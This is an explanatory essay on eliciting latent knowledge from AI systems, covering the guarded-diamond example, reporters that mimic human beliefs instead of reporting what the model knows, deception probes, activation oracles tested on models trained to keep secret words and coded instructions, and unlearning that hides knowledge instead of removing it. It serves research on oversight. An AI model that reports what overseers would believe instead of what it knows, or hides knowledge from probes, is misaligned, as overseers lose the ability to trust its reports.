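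Anthropic suggested in 2026 that language models learn from text to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that the assistant people talk to is one of them. If this is right, the assistant's goals probably rely on human concepts of character, such as honesty or kindness, which are common in the text. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts this account for the sake of argument but objects that the text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI. If further training made a model far more capable than any person, the model would have to extrapolate how its character would behave, and it might not do so in the way people would want on reflection.

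In the corridor example, too, a map based on four squares has to assign some value to the new middle square, and the old goal doesn't determine which value is right. A designer can check the answer for five squares by looking at the table, but checking a language model would require reliable answers about what it knows and intends, including in cases people can't judge for themselves. Research on eliciting latent knowledge aims to get such answers.

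## Reading a model's knowledge in human terms

A network that predicts its observations well must carry information about whatever produces them, including things that no person can see. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They called ontology identification a crucial part of it, but could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

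### The guarded vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge only the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake or puts a screen in front of the camera, the video may look just as good as if the diamond were safe. More cameras help only until the system finds a sequence that looks good on all of them. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the video correctly without representing the fake or the screen somehow, so in that sense it "knows" what happened.

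The developers could therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, since people would easily notice its attempts at tampering.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* works out the answer from the predictor's own representation of the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

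| What happens | What a person would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera with an obvious photograph and takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen and takes it | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the first three rows, where both reporters answer correctly and get the same score, so more data of this kind would not distinguish them. A case like the fourth row would, but people labelling it from the video would wrongly answer "yes", and training would then reward the human simulator for giving the same answer.

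### What better feedback can and can't do

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. If $o$ is what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ stands for the probabilities in its model of the world, then $y$ is an honest answer to a question about $Y$ when

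$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y'\mid o)\quad\text{for every other value } y'$$

In one of their examples, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that does as well as possible in training simulates the engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss a subtle fault elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the engineer.

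The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It covers training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour and do not favour any agent over others that behave equally well. Real training does favour some, such as those with simpler networks, and developers can also look inside a network. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their theorem applies even without ontology mismatch.

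Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it could fail. One proposal was to have a person plan a deception and label the result, since the planner knows what really happened. But a reporter could simulate an exceptionally careful observer who checks for every trick a person might think of, and still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

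Another proposal was to let AI assistants teach people that physics. The breaker answered that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that explains them to people. The builder then suggested that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model would have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", and people would no longer know how to use it to answer their original question.

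### Why mismatch makes the translator harder to learn

A preference for simple solutions might separate the two reporters even if data can't. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator only needs to map human concepts to the predictor's. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator can find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the room.

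But the dictionary gets longer as the two ontologies diverge. Let $H$ be the complexity of the human simulator and $T$ that of the translator. A penalty on complexity favours the translator only while $T<H$. $H$ depends on people and is the same for every predictor. $T$ grows if the translator has to map quantum fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to solid objects to answer a question about a diamond. For a sufficiently large and unfamiliar predictor, $T$ could exceed $H$ even if the reporter had to answer only one question.

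Penalising computing time has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about it. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to work through the human model's reasoning from the start. The translator might therefore be faster if the training cases required enough difficult reasoning. If the cases were easy for a person, the simulator's computing time would stay fixed while the translator's grew with the predictor, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator.

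Another approach is to compare a reporter's answers across cases. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. They would still have to make sure that the reporters respond to the diamond and not to some other hidden difference between the worlds.

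All these objections concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues did not think an AI was very likely to reason directly in terms of fundamental physics. They worried more about "messy" mismatches, in which parts of a network's computation have no short description in human terms. Natural latents don't remove this worry, because the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit how complicated it can be.

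### Extending a concept beyond human judgments

*Automated ontology identification* aims to extend a human concept to cases that no person has judged. A method that reliably learned a translator from easy cases would achieve this. To see what such a method would imply, suppose it has two modest guarantees. Its reporters never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although they may wrongly answer "no", and each reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

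Every new "yes" is correct, so the developers could add these cases to the easy set as training labels, train another predictor and reporter, and repeat. If they can always find a predictor that computes something useful about the remaining cases, they can keep expanding the set, though each round might add too little for it to ever cover every case.

This is surprising because some cases seem to need a value judgment. A surgical robot could rebuild a dog as its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all work, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could label thousands of dogs as healthy or sick without settling whether this one is healthy. If the robot did the same to a diamond, the owner wouldn't care. Which changes matter depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, but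 the labels covered only factual questions about familiar cases.

The reporter could say "ambiguous" about the dog, and the system could avoid plans that lead to ambiguous cases. But the reporter would need to recognise that mirroring is a problem for dogs and not for diamonds, which again requires some knowledge of human purposes. The reporter could also refuse to answer whenever a case looked unusual, but the system would then reject many harmless plans. Christiano and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by restricting ELK to clear questions. For example, a diamond that a thief has carried away behind a screen is plainly not in the room, although nobody watching the video can tell.

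The argument's assumption that a useful predictor can always be found is also weak. If some cases depend on human values, a predictor that is useful for them must already contain information about those values, so the labels don't have to supply it. A language model could have this information, because people write a lot about what they want from dogs. But it might contain several candidate concepts, such as "has working organs" and "can live a normal life", that agree on every ordinary dog. The labels would not determine which one the reporter should use.

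### Probes

Today's methods use a network's internal activity, so they don't rely on its answers alone, but they don't guarantee a direct translator. Probing requires that people already have the concept and can label examples of it, and that the network represents it in a form a simple classifier can read. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes on line breaking until they knew which variables to look for.

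Probes can work well for familiar concepts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeats an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained a probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. The probe reads the network's activity after layer 22. It reached an AUC of 0.963 on role-played deception, where 1 is a perfect score. It caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

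The probe's usefulness depends on how common deception is. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 answers the probe would catch about 87 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 999 others, so only 8% of its warnings would be correct. The estimate also assumes that real deception looks like role-played deception inside the network. A reporter that simulates human beliefs might show no sign of deception, because it would be correctly answering a different question from the one people meant.

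Some probes don't use human labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction in the network's activity that separates statements from their negations. Truth should separate them, because exactly one statement in each pair is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a data set may contain other features that people can't detect and that are more prominent in the network than truth. In the vault, "what a person would believe" also separates "the diamond is in the room" from "the diamond is not in the room", so consistency alone doesn't distinguish the translator from the simulator.

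### Sparse features with labels added later

A second method is to look for a network's own units of meaning before naming them. Researchers had found neurons in image networks that seemed to mix unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (cited in Anthropic 2023). A popular explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. In later work on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic assumed that superposition occurs and that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity.

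A sparse autoencoder, the tool Kirchner used to test condensation, searches for such directions by learning to rebuild the network's activity from a few features at a time. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

A sparse autoencoder can find a concept that people don't have, but they can't name it without having the concept, so the labeller may choose the nearest human one. A wrong label can still be convincing. In VGG-16, cages scored high on a dimension labelled "animal", while some animals scored very low. Common overall scores for sparse autoencoders don't establish whether a label is right either, because they often can't distinguish what the network learned from structure that was already in its inputs.

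The features also depend on the method that finds them, which makes it harder to regard any one list of features as the model's ontology. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds features from groups of neurons that are active together. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these steered the models' behaviour better than sparse autoencoders' features did.

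### Models that put activity into words

Another possibility is to train a model to answer questions about internal activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. The question to this "oracle" contains placeholder tokens. Early in the network, the researchers add a vector $v_i$ from the studied model to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

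$$h_i' = h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. It learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks of guessing the words just before or after the text that produced the vectors.

The researchers tested the oracles on models whose later training had taught them something that did not appear in the input text. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. In another, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them.

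| What the oracle had to find | Correct answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word | 21% | 4% (best earlier interpretability method) |
| The coded instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier interpretability method) |
| Facts about invented people (open models) | about 14% | about 5% (oracle without the special training) |

The oracle beat the earlier methods but still got the secret word wrong about four times in five. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did better on the invented people, with 35% accuracy. The low scores on this task may partly reflect what the studied models had learned, since they answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

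An oracle can report only what it can put into words, and its training raises the ELK problem again. An oracle trained to answer "Is this statement true?" could learn either to translate what the studied model represents or to predict which statements people label as true. The task of guessing the surrounding words has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but it trains the oracle to recover text rather than the facts behind it.

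More specialised training can make an oracle worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained oracles further on activity from models with secret words and found that the oracles could develop blind spots for particular concepts. An auditor relying on such an oracle might take its failure to report a concept as evidence that the concept was absent.

The same paper describes *natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. One model describes a vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Comparing the rebuilt vector with the original gives a way to judge the description without knowing the right answer, much as de Blanc tested his maps by translating to the other model and back. But the two models could succeed by using words with meanings that people don't share, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that people understand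 the description correctly.

### How readable are single neurons?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) questions whether networks are as tangled as the superposition account suggested, and argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. In a preliminary check that counted the positive and negative activity of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, about 90% of these "poles" had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may have developed in small steps. One first detected "iy", then extended to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

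In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to alter many neurons to change a model's answer about a fact, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact.

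One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the output "John" when the text concerns either a password-cracking program called John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's role is easier to describe by this output than by its inputs, which mix hacking with scripture. But the role still isn't a human concept, because people call both "John" without thinking of them as one kind of thing.

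In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more systematic tests. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the specialised neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of neurons, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A description of a "boat" neuron would pass this test even if it were wrong about whether the neuron responds to rafts. The researchers also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

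The amount of activity that matters is still large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who could read each of these neurons would still have to work out what they mean together.

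Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the main directions in which activity varied. AlexNet is much older than the models in the recent studies, and Cammarata attributes some of the tangles in early image networks to design faults that later designs removed.

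Readable neurons already have some practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other teams had trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which the models' answers would not have revealed.

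These results weaken the fear that networks consist mostly of parts with no short description. They provide less evidence that people can read off the answer to a question such as whether the diamond is in the room, because that answer may depend on thousands of neurons in combination. Cammarata's 90% also depends on a judgment about what counts as "one thing", and Cammarata says it changes with the threshold. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* gave more immediate safety work as the reason, including detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in models' written reasoning.

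### Teaching machine concepts to people

People might be able to learn a machine's concept even if it has no human counterpart. Schut and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated the concept. The concept also had to be easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's own games than in terms of human games, which suggested that people didn't already have it.

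Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated some of these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions. So a person can learn a concept from a machine through examples, without anyone first translating it into familiar terms.

Four players are too few to show how large or reliable the effect is, and practice with difficult positions might account for some of it. Better moves also don't prove that a grandmaster has learned AlphaZero's concept rather than a similar one that leads to the same moves. Chess is also a favourable case because the grandmasters could compare their moves with those of a program known to play better. People in the vault example have no such source of correct answers.

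In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words encourage people to assume that a machine's concept is the same as the nearest human one. They propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. Each word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

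In a proof of concept, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained the vectors for those words. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples mainly show that a machine can learn to respond to human concepts. If only the machine had the concept, people would have to learn the word from examples of its use. They could agree with the machine on every example and still apply the word differently to a new case.
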